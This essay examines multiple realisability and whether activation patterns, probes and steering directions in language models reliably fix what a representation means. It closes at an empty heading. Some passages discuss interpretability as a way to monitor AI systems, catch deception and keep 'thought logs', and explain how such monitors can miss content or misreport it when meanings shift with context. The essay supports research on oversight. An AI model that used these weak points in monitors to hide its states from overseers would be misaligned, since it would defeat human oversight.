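# Multiple realisability and whether neural realisers fix the content of AI representations

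## Realisers, content and the two questions about them

Multiple realisability is the thesis that one mental or representational kind can occur in relevantly different physical or computational states. Philosophers of mind have argued about it since 1967, when Hilary Putnam used it to argue against the view that every kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. It now matters to artificial intelligence because researchers try to work out what a neural network represents by examining the numbers inside it. If a given pattern of numbers always had the same meaning, they could compile a dictionary once and keep using it. But perhaps different patterns can have the same meaning, or the same pattern can have different meanings. Either would make the dictionary unreliable, though for different reasons.

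### Content and realiser

The *content* of a representation is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case. Its *realiser*, which philosophers of representation usually call the vehicle, is the particular state that carries this content. The lines on a road map are ink, for example, but they represent roads, and smudging the ink does not close a road. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, ties having content to having a condition under which the representation is accurate. A map has such a condition because it can be right or wrong about the roads, unlike a puddle of ink.

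Egan's example of an adding machine shows how realisers and content are related in a mechanism. Two physical states of the machine jointly cause a third. One mapping groups these physical states into numerals, say "2", "3" and "5", and another maps the numerals to the numbers two, three and five. The physical states have the same effects on one another whatever anybody takes the numerals to mean, so the causal powers belong to the realiser. A theory of content has to justify the second mapping, from numerals to numbers.

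An artificial neural network has the same two sides. It consists of layers, each of which takes in lists of numbers, combines them using weights set by training, and passes new lists to the next layer. In a language model, the input is text cut into short pieces, and every layer produces one list, called an *activation vector*, for each piece. The realiser of interest is some pattern in these vectors. The voltages in the chip matter less, since the same network can run on different chips.

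Researchers who study the inside of networks have not always distinguished content from realiser. Interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms what these systems are doing, relies heavily on the word "feature", and *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* documents two uses of it in the field's best-known papers. Sometimes a feature is a curve or a dog's snout in the picture. At other times it is the neuron, or the region of activation space, that responds to the curve. This confusion matters because it conflates what a model represents (dogs, or merely fluffy things?) with which part of the network represents it.

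### Directions, with two numbers

Activation vectors in language models typically contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how people read them. Let the activation vector be (3, 4). A *direction* is a line in the space of such vectors along which some property appears to vary, and we can write it as a vector of length one, say (0.6, 0.8). Projecting the activation vector onto the direction means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

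3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5

Suppose true sentences tend to score high along this line and false ones low. A sentence with the vector (−1, −2) scores −2.2, so we would guess it is false.

Much work of this sort assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states it as follows: each concept C<sub>i</sub> has its own vector c<sub>i</sub>, and the network's activation vector h is the sum of the vectors of all the concepts present, h = c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub>. According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), this assumption unifies several popular methods, including *probes* (simple classifiers trained to read a property from activation vectors) and *sparse autoencoders* (tools that rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned features).

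Suppose the context changes so that the earlier text is in French, and that this adds the vector (2, −1.5). The activation vector moves from (3, 4) to (5, 2.5), but the score is still 5 because the added vector is at a right angle to the direction. The realiser has changed if it is the whole activation vector, but not if it is the position along the direction.

As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), researchers think that real networks fit more features into a layer than it has neurons by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Adding (2, −1.4) instead would move the score to 5.08. One error that small may be harmless, but many can add up.

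The realiser may also be further from the raw activation values than a position along a line is. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) observes that a trained network often matches a simple algorithm only after some translation, such as a rotation of the axes. In the example, rotating the axes so that one of them lies along the direction makes the score a single coordinate. In one of the paper's own cases, the realiser cannot be just a set of points in activation space, and one has to describe it through the operations that act on those points. Anyone who claims that "the realiser" is constant therefore needs to specify what they count as the realiser.

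### Three kinds of variation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines the thesis about minds as the claim that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind, such as pain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science requires the realisers to be *relevantly* different, and offers memory as an example, since humans remember using the hippocampus and bees using mushroom bodies. Water, by contrast, is not multiply realised, because all water is H<sub>2</sub>O.

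Memory in humans and bees is an example of variation **between systems**. Another would be two separately trained networks that represent the same city with different activation patterns.

Realisers can also vary within one system, over time or between components. The philosopher Ronald Endicott pointed to the plasticity of individual brains, in which a different structure may take over a function after an injury. Further training could similarly shift a function to a different structure in a network, and two layers of one network might carry the same content in different ways at the same time.

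Finally, realisers can vary **within one system across contexts**, where *context* means what else the system is processing or has processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. Terence Horgan wrote in 1993 that, for all anyone knew, a mental state might have radically different realisers even in one person, given the structure of that person's nervous system at a single moment. A language model in ordinary use comes close to this case, since its weights stay fixed during a conversation while its activations change with every word. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places a system's standing beliefs in the weights and its currently active ones in the activations. One standing belief might therefore correspond to different activations on different occasions.

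Evidence for one of these kinds of variation is not evidence for the others, and some cause more trouble than others. David Lewis compared the matter to a lottery. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" are compatible if they refer to different weeks. Likewise, pain may be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. On this reasoning, variation between systems is only a nuisance for someone who monitors a single network, since they need a separate dictionary for each network. Variation across contexts is more serious, because a dictionary that had to be rewritten for every conversation would be of little use.

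The word "relevantly" also excludes many apparent cases of multiple realisation. Lawrence Shapiro denies that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are two realisations of a corkscrew, because they do not differ in any property that helps to pull a cork. Similarly, the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) do not differ relevantly if later layers respond only to the score along the direction, but they may be different realisers if later layers also respond to the rest of the vector.

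### Necessary and sufficient

A realiser is *necessary* for a content if the content never occurs without it, and *sufficient* if the realiser never occurs without the content. If a content simply is a certain activation pattern, then that pattern is both necessary and sufficient for it.

Multiple realisability refutes only the claim that a particular realiser is necessary. If both "2" and "II" stand for the number two, then neither numeral is necessary for representing two. "II" can still be a reliable sign of two, since it might never stand for anything else. *Two Views of Realization* (Wilson 2001) describes how materialist philosophers, once they accepted that mental states have many realisers, stopped calling the physical state necessary and sufficient for the mental state and called it only sufficient. Robert Richardson made a parallel point about scientific reduction in 1979.

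To show that a realiser is not enough to fix content, we need the reverse case, in which the same realiser has different contents. Many written words are examples. The letters "gift" mean a present in English and poison in German.

| Case | Example in writing | Possible example in a network | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One content, many realisers | "2" and "II" both stand for two | Different activation vectors represent the same city | No single realiser is necessary for the content | That any of the realisers is insufficient |
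| One realiser, many contents | "gift" in English and in German | The same activation pattern represents different things in different conversations | The realiser is not sufficient for either content | That either content has other realisers |

Cases of one realiser with many contents may disappear when we describe the realiser more fully. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated features of the input. In the example above, a neuron with the value 3 could belong to the vector (3, 4), which scores 5, or to (3, −2.25), which scores 0. The neuron alone is therefore not enough to fix the content, though the direction may be.

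Wilson's distinction between core and total realisers generalises this point. Clogged arteries and a strong heart are the *core* realiser of a blood pressure of 120/80, the part that most obviously produces it, but they guarantee that reading only if the rest of the circulatory system is in the right state. The *total* realiser is a state of the whole system, including the core, that is sufficient for the reading under normal background conditions. An activation vector at one layer looks like a core realiser at best, since its effects depend on later layers and on activations at other positions. The same vector could therefore have different contents in different contexts, even if the state of the whole network fixed its content every time. Wilson goes further and argues that for many mental states the total realiser extends beyond the individual into the environment.

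A realiser can also fail to fix content when its context stays the same. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, consider cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. If carrying information is enough for representing, such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once. We can't tell from the constancy of its response whether its content is one of these or none in particular. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the same difficulty with a case that goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a horse in poor light sets off the activation that dogs normally set off. The activation might represent a dog, and so misrepresent the horse, or it might represent dog-or-badly-lit-horse, and so be correct. The correlation is the same on either reading.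 Comparing whole networks doesn't help either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that two models can have similar representational geometries without being sensitive to the same property of the input.

### Is there an anchor?

The first question is whether a representation's realiser stays constant when the context changes. The second is whether that constancy, if it exists, would fix the representation's content. Once researchers have settled what counts as the same pattern, they can study constancy by comparing activations recorded in many contexts. The second question depends on what gives a representation its meaning, which comparing activations cannot establish by itself. Even if the realiser varies, realisers might still fix content, because the same content might have several realisers, each sufficient for it.

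Both questions bear on whether networks contain an *anchor*, a feature that people can rely on to show that a representation still has the same content. An anchor must keep working in the contexts where people will use it, but it need not be what gives the representation its content. For example, we can read a room's temperature from the height of a mercury column, even though the column does not make the room warm. If the realiser is not necessary for the content, a monitor that detects the realiser will miss some occurrences of the content. If the realiser is not sufficient, the monitor will sometimes report the content when it is absent. A safety team would have to fix these two failures separately.

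People want an anchor because they want to know what an AI system believes and aims at without having to take its word for it. Williams and colleagues describe the hope of catching deception by finding a mismatch between a model's internal states and its output. Chalmers sets the goal of "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and similar states. He stresses that such a record must distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", even though the concepts *kill* and *humans* may both be active in each case. It must also distinguish believing that a war has started from having that as a goal. Because a log covers a stretch of time, its entries are comparable only if a pattern means the same thing at the start of a conversation and fifty turns later, or if there is some way to tell that its meaning has changed.

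Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give a further reason to look at changes of context in particular. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they distinguish believing something from accepting it as a working assumption. Acceptance, unlike belief, varies with what is at stake, so telling them apart requires readings from more than one setting.

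Four views of what fixes meaning lead to different expectations about anchors. The simplest view is that a fixed activation pattern carries a fixed meaning. People rely on something like this when they train a probe on some sentences and trust it on others, or steer a model by adding the same vector to its activations everywhere. Functionalists hold that a state's causes and effects within the system fix its meaning, so realisers may vary as long as the role stays the same. A structural view holds that the distances and similarities among activation patterns fix their meaning, whatever their absolute positions. Externalists hold that meaning depends partly on the surrounding world, on history or on use. In their most famous case, Putnam's Twin Earth, two people who are internally alike use the word "water" for different substances.

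## The view that a fixed activation pattern carries a fixed meaning

The simplest candidate for what fixes a representation's content is the realiser itself. If a network's concept of truth is identical to a certain activation pattern, anyone who can detect the pattern can read the content, whatever else is in the conversation. Philosophers defended a similar claim about human minds in the 1950s and considered what would count as evidence for it.

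### Brain states and mental states

The mind-brain identity theory holds that types of mental state are types of brain state. Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956) proposed that consciousness is a process in the brain in the same sense that lightning is a motion of electric charges. Many philosophers thought that logic alone ruled this out, because "pain" does not mean the same as any description of the brain. Place replied that a man's table may be an old packing case, although "table" does not mean "packing case", and that we learn such facts by observation.

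Place also denied that correlation is enough for identity. The tides follow the phases of the moon, yet nobody takes a record of tide levels to be a record of the moon. Lightning involves more than a correlation, because the theory of electric charges explains why an observer sees a flash. Consciousness could likewise be identified with a brain process only if that process explained what people report about their experiences.

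Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, argued that sensations are strictly identical to brain processes, not merely correlated with them as footprints are with a burglar. If sensations were something more than brain processes, science would need extra laws linking them to arrangements of perhaps billions of neurons, and Smart could not believe in such laws. He answered the objection that people can describe their aches while knowing nothing about the brain by pointing out that they can also talk about lightning without knowing anything about electricity.

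The early identity theory covered much less than an account of content needs. Place applied it to sensations and mental images, but analysed believing and wanting as dispositions to behave. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*, philosophers divided into camps only when David Armstrong claimed that all mental states are physical, including intentional states (those that are about something).

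### Why a symbol might need a stable form

Jerry Fodor gave a reason to expect content in particular to have stable realisers. He held that thinking is computation over mental symbols, and that computation responds to a symbol's form and never directly to its meaning. Suppose Ana believes that if it is raining the match is off, and then sees that it is raining. She can conclude that the match is off only if some mechanism in her detects that the same symbol occurs in her new belief and in the first half of the conditional, and it can detect this only by the symbol's form. If content is to help explain why she stays at home, each symbol must belong to a physical or formal type that the mechanism can identify whenever the symbol recurs.

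Both kinds of instability would undermine the explanation. If the symbol for rain took a different form in the second belief, the mechanism would not match it to the symbol in the first, and Ana would set off for the ground. If the form stayed the same but its meaning changed, she would reach her conclusion by accident, like someone who switches halfway through an argument from the English word "gift" to the German one, which means "poison".

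Fodor's argument requires something weaker than identical activation vectors. A form can be coarser than the physical state that carries it, just as the same letter can appear in ink or on a screen. Fodor argued in 1974 that psychological kinds have many physical realisers, so he needed a form to be stable only within one thinker and could let it differ between species. In a network, a position along a direction in activation space could be such a form.

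The argument assumes that each content has its own carrier. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, saw no reason to take this for granted. Suppose a sheet of paper carries the information that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy (both are suburbs of Melbourne). If the sheet is covered with sentences, we may be able to cut out a snippet that carries exactly this information. If it is a map, any piece that shows the two suburbs will also show something else, such as their size or the street along their border. Lewis adds that a hologram or a neural network is even less like a page of writing. If the networks in language models represent things in this way, a single belief may have no realiser of its own that could fix its content.

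### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present, so a researcher would be able to subtract one concept and leave the others. In 2023 Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch distinguished three things people had meant by the hypothesis. The first is that the difference between the vectors for paired words, such as "king" and "queen", points the same way as the difference for other such pairs. The second is that a linear probe can read the concept from the activations. The third is that adding a vector changes the concept in the output and leaves unrelated concepts alone.

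Training a probe takes a set of sentences with known labels, say true and false statements about cities. The researcher runs each sentence through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and saves the activation vector h at one layer. The probe has its own weights w and a constant b, and it turns each vector into a probability that the sentence is true:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>)

Here w·h is the same kind of score as before, with w in place of the direction. Let the weights and the constant start at zero, so that every sentence gets a probability of 0.5. Logistic regression, the usual method, then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct labels. Each sentence contributes an adjustment proportional to (y − p)h, where y is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. With one true sentence at (3, 4) and one false one at (−1, −2), the total is

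(1 − 0.5)(3, 4) + (0 − 0.5)(−1, −2) = (2, 3)

Moving a tenth of the way gives w = (0.2, 0.3), and b stays at zero because its two adjustments cancel. The true sentence now has a score of 1.8 and a probability of 0.86, and the false one has a score of −0.8 and a probability of 0.31. The procedure repeats this over many sentences until the fit stops improving. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences, ideally about other subjects. The probe's direction is w scaled to length one, which is about (0.55, 0.83) after this single step.

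Steering starts from a direction v and adds a multiple of it while the network is running:

h′ = h + αv

With v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, adding αv moves the false sentence's vector from (−1, −2) to (2, 2) and raises its score from −2.2 to 2.8. Later layers then compute from the altered vector. The researcher checks whether the output changes as it would if the sentence were true. A large α can garble the text, so the researcher has to choose it carefully.

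Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark applied both methods to truth in 2023. Probes trained on one set of simple factual statements also worked on others, and shifting activations along a probe's direction could make a model treat false statements as true, or true statements as false. In the same year, Andy Zou and colleagues used similar methods to read and control broader properties such as honesty and power-seeking.

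Success at both probing and steering is stronger evidence than success at either alone. An accurate probe shows only that a linear classifier can find the information. The network might not use it, or the probe might be detecting something that merely correlates with truth, such as how common a phrase is, as in Place's case of the moon and the tides. Steering adds a causal test, but a large enough push may produce an effect through a route that the network never uses in ordinary operation. If one direction both tracks truth in ordinary text and changes the output in the way truth would, the natural explanation is that the network uses that direction to carry truth. This comes closer to meeting Place's requirement for lightning, because the realiser now explains some of what we observe.

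However, the inference depends on reading and steering using the same direction. In the analysis by Park, Choe and Veitch, a concept has one vector for reading and another for steering, and converting one into the other requires a suitable way of measuring lengths and angles.

### Reading and steering in four models

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, tested reading and steering on four open language models with roughly 4 to 32 billion weights. They kept only the sign of each number in the activation vector and, without training a probe, looked for positions where the words for a concept tend to have the same sign.

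They chose 175 concepts, including animals, emotions and programming constructs, and picked 50 words for each by hand. For every position they compared the share of the concept's words with a positive number there, p<sup>+</sup>, with the share among the rest of the vocabulary, p<sup>−</sup>:

score = (1 + |p<sup>+</sup> − p<sup>−</sup>|) / 2

A position that is positive for 90% of animal words and 20% of other words scores 0.85. All positions scoring at least 0.75 make up the concept's pattern, and a new word counts as an instance to the extent that its signs match the pattern.

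For words in isolation this worked almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995 or higher in all four models. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random word with the concept above a random word without it, so guessing would score 0.5. With thousands of positions to search, some agreement will arise by luck, so the researchers also ran the search on random sets of 50 words. The best single position scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average for real concepts, while 95% of the random sets stayed below about 0.65.

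The same patterns did less well in running text, with an average AUC between 0.82 and 0.96. At the lower figure, a word without the concept outscores a word with it in 18 out of 100 pairs. About 58% of positions kept their sign when the words moved into sentences. Nalagatla and colleagues report that the positions that flipped had small values and fell below the threshold for the pattern. This makes the flips less worrying, but the detector still lost accuracy. For words with two senses, the pattern scored higher in the matching context in 69 to 83% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. So the activations reflect which sense a word has, but not reliably enough to look up its meaning from the pattern alone.

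The researchers steered the network with a second pattern for each of twelve concepts, derived from the weights that turn its final activations into words. They added this pattern inside the middle layers until the concept appeared. In one model, the food pattern led the opening "Yesterday I went to the" to continue with a supermarket, while the emotion pattern led to a mother in hospital. A language model used as a judge rated the output as fluent and about the intended concept 60 to 77% of the time.

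Reading and steering both succeeded, but with different patterns. A position's usefulness for reading barely predicted its usefulness for steering (the rank correlation was between 0.01 and 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order). The two successes therefore don't establish a single shared realiser. Another experiment in the paper better supports the view that the network uses the reading pattern. Flipping the signs of a concept's pattern while the model was running lowered the model's preference for that concept's words, whereas flipping other positions had no effect. The effect appeared only after several hundred flips, so if there is a realiser here, it is spread widely over the vector. Forcing the signs towards the pattern had no effect, but most of them already agreed with it, so this result is little evidence about whether the pattern is sufficient for the concept.

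### Identities that hold within one structure

The standard objection to identity theory is Putnam's argument from multiple realisability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, identity seems to need a one-to-one correlation between mental and physical types, but multiple realisability makes the correlation one-to-many. David Lewis replied that identities can be relative to a domain, just as the winning number in a lottery differs from week to week.

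Scientists already accept such identities in the case of temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, temperature in a gas is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules, while in a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate in place, it is the mean of their maximal kinetic energy. Even a vacuum can have a temperature. Physicists do not conclude from these differences that temperature is non-physical.

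Jaegwon Kim proposed an explicit form of the restricted identity: among creatures that share a structure S, those in mental state M are exactly those in physical state P. Lewis stresses that such an identity still connects types, since a whole class of creatures can share both states on many occasions.

We can write a claim of the same form for a network. If X is a copy of model S, then X represents a sentence as true if and only if X's activations at layer 20 score above 1 along direction v. A different model that uses another direction is not a counterexample, because the claim covers only copies of S. But a single conversation would refute the claim if S did not represent a sentence as true when the score was above 1, or did represent it as true when the score was 1 or below. Researchers have reported concept vectors that shift with context and truth directions that reverse during a conversation,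 so such counterexamples are a real possibility.

Kim and John Bickle also argued from the success of neuroscience. Researchers study the visual system of macaques to learn about human vision, which would make little sense if the two brains realised vision in radically different ways. A similar argument applies to probes. When a probe trained on some sentences works on quite different ones, the most likely reason is that the same pattern recurs. But this is evidence only about contexts like those tested, and a monitor also has to work in untested ones.

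Restricting an identity also means deciding which systems belong together. Lewis wanted to allow for a madman whose pain has unusual causes and effects. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) explains that, for Lewis, someone is in pain if they are in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. A population is a better candidate if it is ours, if the individual belongs to it, if the individual is not exceptional in it, or if it is a natural kind such as a species.

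Language models have no species to settle which of them should be grouped together. Suppose a developer trains a copy of S further, and the truth pattern no longer affects the copy's answers as it did in S. If we group the copy with S, the pattern may still count as representing truth, as the madman's state still counts as pain, but if we treat the copy as a new structure, we have to ask again what the pattern represents. The second choice is surely better for safety monitoring, because a monitor that relied on the copy's ancestry would keep reporting truth after the pattern had stopped playing that role.

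### How small the domain can become

Kim expected his structure types to be narrower than species. If realisers also vary within one individual, each type may have to be limited to an individual at a particular time. Ned Block objected in 1978 that psychology would lose most of its generalisations if it used kinds narrow enough to match neural ones.

Some variation does not require the domain to shrink. Bickle pointed out that a volume of gas can have the same temperature under indefinitely many arrangements of its molecules. Two molecules with energies of 2 and 8 have the same mean energy as two with energies of 5 and 5. Different activation patterns can likewise have the same score along a direction. For instance, (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) both score 5 along (0.6, 0.8). The view requires some such quantity in a network to stay fixed across contexts, and researchers should specify it before they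 look at the new contexts.

If no single quantity stays fixed, one can still list the patterns and say that the content is present whenever pattern A, B or C is. Lewis thought it absurd to treat such a list as a cause. When someone fries meat in Footscray, the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora does not cause the meat to cook. A list is enough for a monitor if none of the patterns ever occurs without the content, but somebody has to find every pattern on it.

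| Domain of the identity | What it would let a researcher do | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| All networks | Use one dictionary everywhere | Two networks with different patterns for one content |
| One model, through further training | Keep the dictionary after updates | A change of pattern after an update |
| One checkpoint (a saved set of weights) | Reuse the dictionary in every conversation until the next update | A change of pattern between conversations |
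| One kind of context | Reuse an entry whenever that kind of context recurs | A change of pattern within that kind |
| One occurrence | Nothing beyond that occurrence | Nothing that a comparison of occurrences could show |

In the last row, the claim has become what philosophers call token identity, the view that each occurrence of a mental state is some particular physical event. Token identity is compatible with any amount of variation, so it doesn't help us interpret the next occurrence. Lewis thought this retreat was unnecessary because restricted identities between types were still available.

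Lewis describes two calculators of the same design. When they add columns of figures, they store the amount carried in a register selected by a switch. He treats the two machines as alike, and advises against saying that a state of register A does the job of carrying seventeen in one and a state of register B does it in the other. Someone who knows the switch's position can read off the amount carried in either case, but someone who doesn't cannot tell whether a seventeen in register A is an amount carried at all. The context of a conversation might act like the switch for an AI's activation patterns.

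An identity restricted to one kind of context is therefore useful only if we can recognise the context without already knowing what the activation pattern means there. We can recognise conversations in French this way, so a researcher could fit a direction on some of them and check it on others. But restricting the identity to "contexts in which this direction means truth" makes it true by definition.

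## The view that functional role fixes meaning and realisers may vary

If no single activation pattern corresponds to a content in every context, it may help to look at what the different patterns do. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain *functional role*, meaning a set of causes and effects within the system, including links to inputs, outputs and other states.

### Putnam's argument

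Putnam's *The nature of mental states* (1975), which first appeared in 1967 as "Psychological Predicates", treats the identity theory as an empirical hypothesis and argues that a rival hypothesis is more likely to be true. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs such as octopuses can all feel pain.
2. If pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, that state must be possible in all of these animals, and in any extraterrestrial that feels pain. It must also be impossible in any creature that cannot feel pain.
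3. It is unlikely that any physical state meets these conditions.
4. Identity theorists make the same claim about every psychological state, so one failure refutes them. Hunger would be enough, if mammals and octopuses are in different physical states when they are hungry.
5. We judge that animals are hungry or thirsty from their behaviour, and similar behaviour is better evidence of similar functional organisation than of similar chemistry.
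6. Pain, hunger and the rest are therefore more likely to be functional states than brain states.

Putnam did not think step 3 was certain. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately but ended up with nearly the same structure, so pain might have done the same. Step 5 depends partly on how we classify animals. We would not call an animal thirsty unless it tended to seek drink and to stop when it had had enough, so we should expect all thirsty animals to have something functional in common.

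To say what a functional state is, Putnam used a *machine table*, which gives the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of state and input. A machine that keeps track of whether a quotation is open needs only two states, and all its probabilities are 0 or 1:

| State | If a quotation mark arrives | If the text ends |
|---|---|---|
| A | Move to B | Output nothing |
| B | Move to A | Output a closing mark |

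On a functionalist reading, state B represents that a quotation is open. The machine table does not specify B's physical make-up, so B could be a raised lever or a high value in an artificial neuron. Putnam allowed that even a body with a soul could satisfy such a table. The table for a creature that feels pain would be far larger and would have to include something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body.

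### Fodor's extension to other sciences

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) applied the argument to every science other than physics. Suppose a science has a law that S<sub>1</sub> events bring about S<sub>2</sub> events. Reducing this law to physics in the traditional way requires a physical kind P<sub>1</sub> that always goes with S<sub>1</sub>, a physical kind P<sub>2</sub> that always goes with S<sub>2</sub>, and a physical law that P<sub>1</sub> events bring about P<sub>2</sub> events.

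Fodor's example is Gresham's law in economics, often summarised as "bad money drives out good". The law covers monetary exchanges, which people make with shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list joined by "or", and no law of physics contains such a list. Fodor expected psychology to be similar, since different neural structures might serve the same psychological function in different organisms, or in one organism at different times.

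Fodor held that the realisers of a psychological state must share whatever properties make them count as that state, such as their effects on behaviour. He also expected psychological laws to have exceptions, because some realisers may lack the usual effects. For example, a network might represent that a quotation is open in a way that works in short passages but fails in long ones. The generalisation that the network closes its quotations would still be useful, but explaining the failures would require examining the realiser.

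### What functionalism implies for an anchor

A network could have a neuron whose value is 4 when a quotation is open in English text and −4 when none is, with the values reversed in French text. If later layers take account of the language, the network will close its quotations correctly in both. A functionalist would say that 4 in English and −4 in French have the same content because they play the same role, and that the value 4 has different contents in the two languages.

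A probe trained on the English text would therefore be wrong about every French sentence, missing each open quotation and detecting one wherever there was none. The realiser is evidence of the content only while it plays the role it played in the training examples.

A researcher who suspects that the role has changed can test it by intervening. They could set the neuron to −4 in a French passage with no open quotation and see whether the network adds a closing mark, or set it to 4 in a passage with an open quotation and see whether the closing mark disappears. Formal versions of this test exist, but their results depend on how freely one may match parts of the network to parts of the role. Such tests are too slow to run on every sentence a model processes, so in practice a functionalist would probably still monitor the realiser and recheck its role in each new kind of context.

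### Coarse descriptions of minds and fine descriptions of brains

Putnam argued that a hungry human and a hungry octopus are in the same mental state but different brain states. Bechtel and Mundale pointed out in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997) that this combines a coarse description of the mind with a fine description of the brain. Humans and octopuses look for different foods in different ways, so on a finer description their hungers differ too. On a coarser description of the brain, neuroscientists find the same areas in many species. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped 47 areas in the human brain, compared 55 species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded.

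Bechtel and Mundale add that neuroscientists rely partly on function to draw the boundaries between brain areas. Brain-imaging studies also average results across several people, which would blur the results if people's brains did the same task in very different ways. They argue that cases of multiple realisation become much harder to find if we describe psychological states and brain states at the same level of detail.

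The same mismatch could arise with language models. Suppose a model produces different activation vectors for "Paris" in a question about the French government and in a question about holidays. If we describe the content as "Paris" in both cases and compare the vectors number by number, one content has two realisers. But if we say that the model represents Paris as a seat of government in the first case and as a place to visit in the second, each content has its own realiser.

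Bechtel and Mundale sensibly recommend choosing the level of detail to suit the purpose of the comparison. They also claim that when different brain activity seems to make no mental difference, the usual reason is that researchers have described the mental states too coarsely. As a general rule, this would protect the identity theory from any evidence, since its defenders could always tell a researcher who found no mental difference to look harder. We need some independent sign of a difference in content, such as a difference in how the model later uses the word.

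### Differences that matter to the function

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro accept that multiple realisation occurs but think it is rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their 2016 book counts two systems as a case of multiple realisation only if they perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways. The differences must also contribute to the sameness of the function, so that the systems are "differently the same".

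This standard rules out some famous examples. Experimenters rerouted the visual nerves of young ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that they saw much less well than normal ferrets and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex, so the function was not quite the same and the structure was not entirely different.

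Shapiro had earlier posed a dilemma for anyone who claims to have found two realisers of one kind. If the two share most of the properties that matter to the function, they are not really different realisers. If they share few, few laws will apply to both, and those will be dull, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

Kenneth Aizawa replied that differences can compensate for one another. Between the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 2.5), the first number rises and the second falls by just enough to leave the score along (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. Shapiro could treat these vectors like the steel and aluminium corkscrews, but the disagreement matters little for monitoring, because a probe along that direction gives the same reading for both vectors. The neuron that swaps its values between English and French is a more serious case, because both the later layers and a probe have to treat the two values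 differently to get the same result.

Carrie Figdor defends multiple realisation with brain-imaging studies, which sometimes find different areas active when the same person repeats a task. She argues that some of these cases, but not all, are genuine multiple realisations. These cases are the nearest human parallel to a model whose activation patterns change between conversations.

Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, suggest that people find multiple realisability obvious because they think of the mind as software, which can run on many machines. They reply that even digestion is like computing in that we can describe it as a function from undigested to digested food, but nobody concludes that stomachs are computers. They add that even if brains do compute, it does not follow that other physical systems could carry out the same computations.

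The doubt about whether brains compute does not apply to a language model, which is a program. The same network can run on different chips, but that does not settle whether several activation patterns within the network realise the same content.

### How much a rich function leaves open

Philosophers usually illustrate multiple realisability with simple devices such as mousetraps. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that brains differ from these devices because their functions are much more complex, and that a complex function limits what can perform it.

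In an old thought experiment, someone replaces your neurons one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. A simple chip might do if neurons only sent all-or-nothing electrical pulses, but they also respond to diffusing chemicals such as nitric oxide, and neighbouring cells called astrocytes regulate the connections between them. Cao also counts a neuron's changes to its own state among its outputs, since they affect how it responds later. The chip would also have to work at the right speed, and even simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A chip that did everything a neuron does might therefore have to be very similar to a neuron.

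A richer function has fewer realisers, as a two-dimensional example shows. If later layers use only the score along (0.6, 0.8), and the role requires that score to be 5, then any vector (x, y) with 0.6x + 0.8y = 5 can play the role. There are infinitely many such vectors, including (3, 4) and (5, 2.5). If later layers also use the score along (0.8, −0.6), and the role requires that score to be 0, then only (3, 4) qualifies, because the second score of (5, 2.5) is 2.5.

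Cao remains a functionalist because she holds that a brain's materials matter only through what they do. Her position leaves open the possibility that a role fixes the content and only one kind of realiser can play that role. In a network where this was true, the realiser would be a good anchor even though the role gave the representation its content.

She is more optimistic about multiple realisation for narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions, where fewer properties matter. She also warns against inferring multiple realisation from outputs. A chess move is the same move whether a computer displays it or speaks it, but this does not show that two systems chose it by the same process. Likewise, a model that gives the same answer in two conversations may have reached it through different internal states.

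### Artificial networks as alternative realisers

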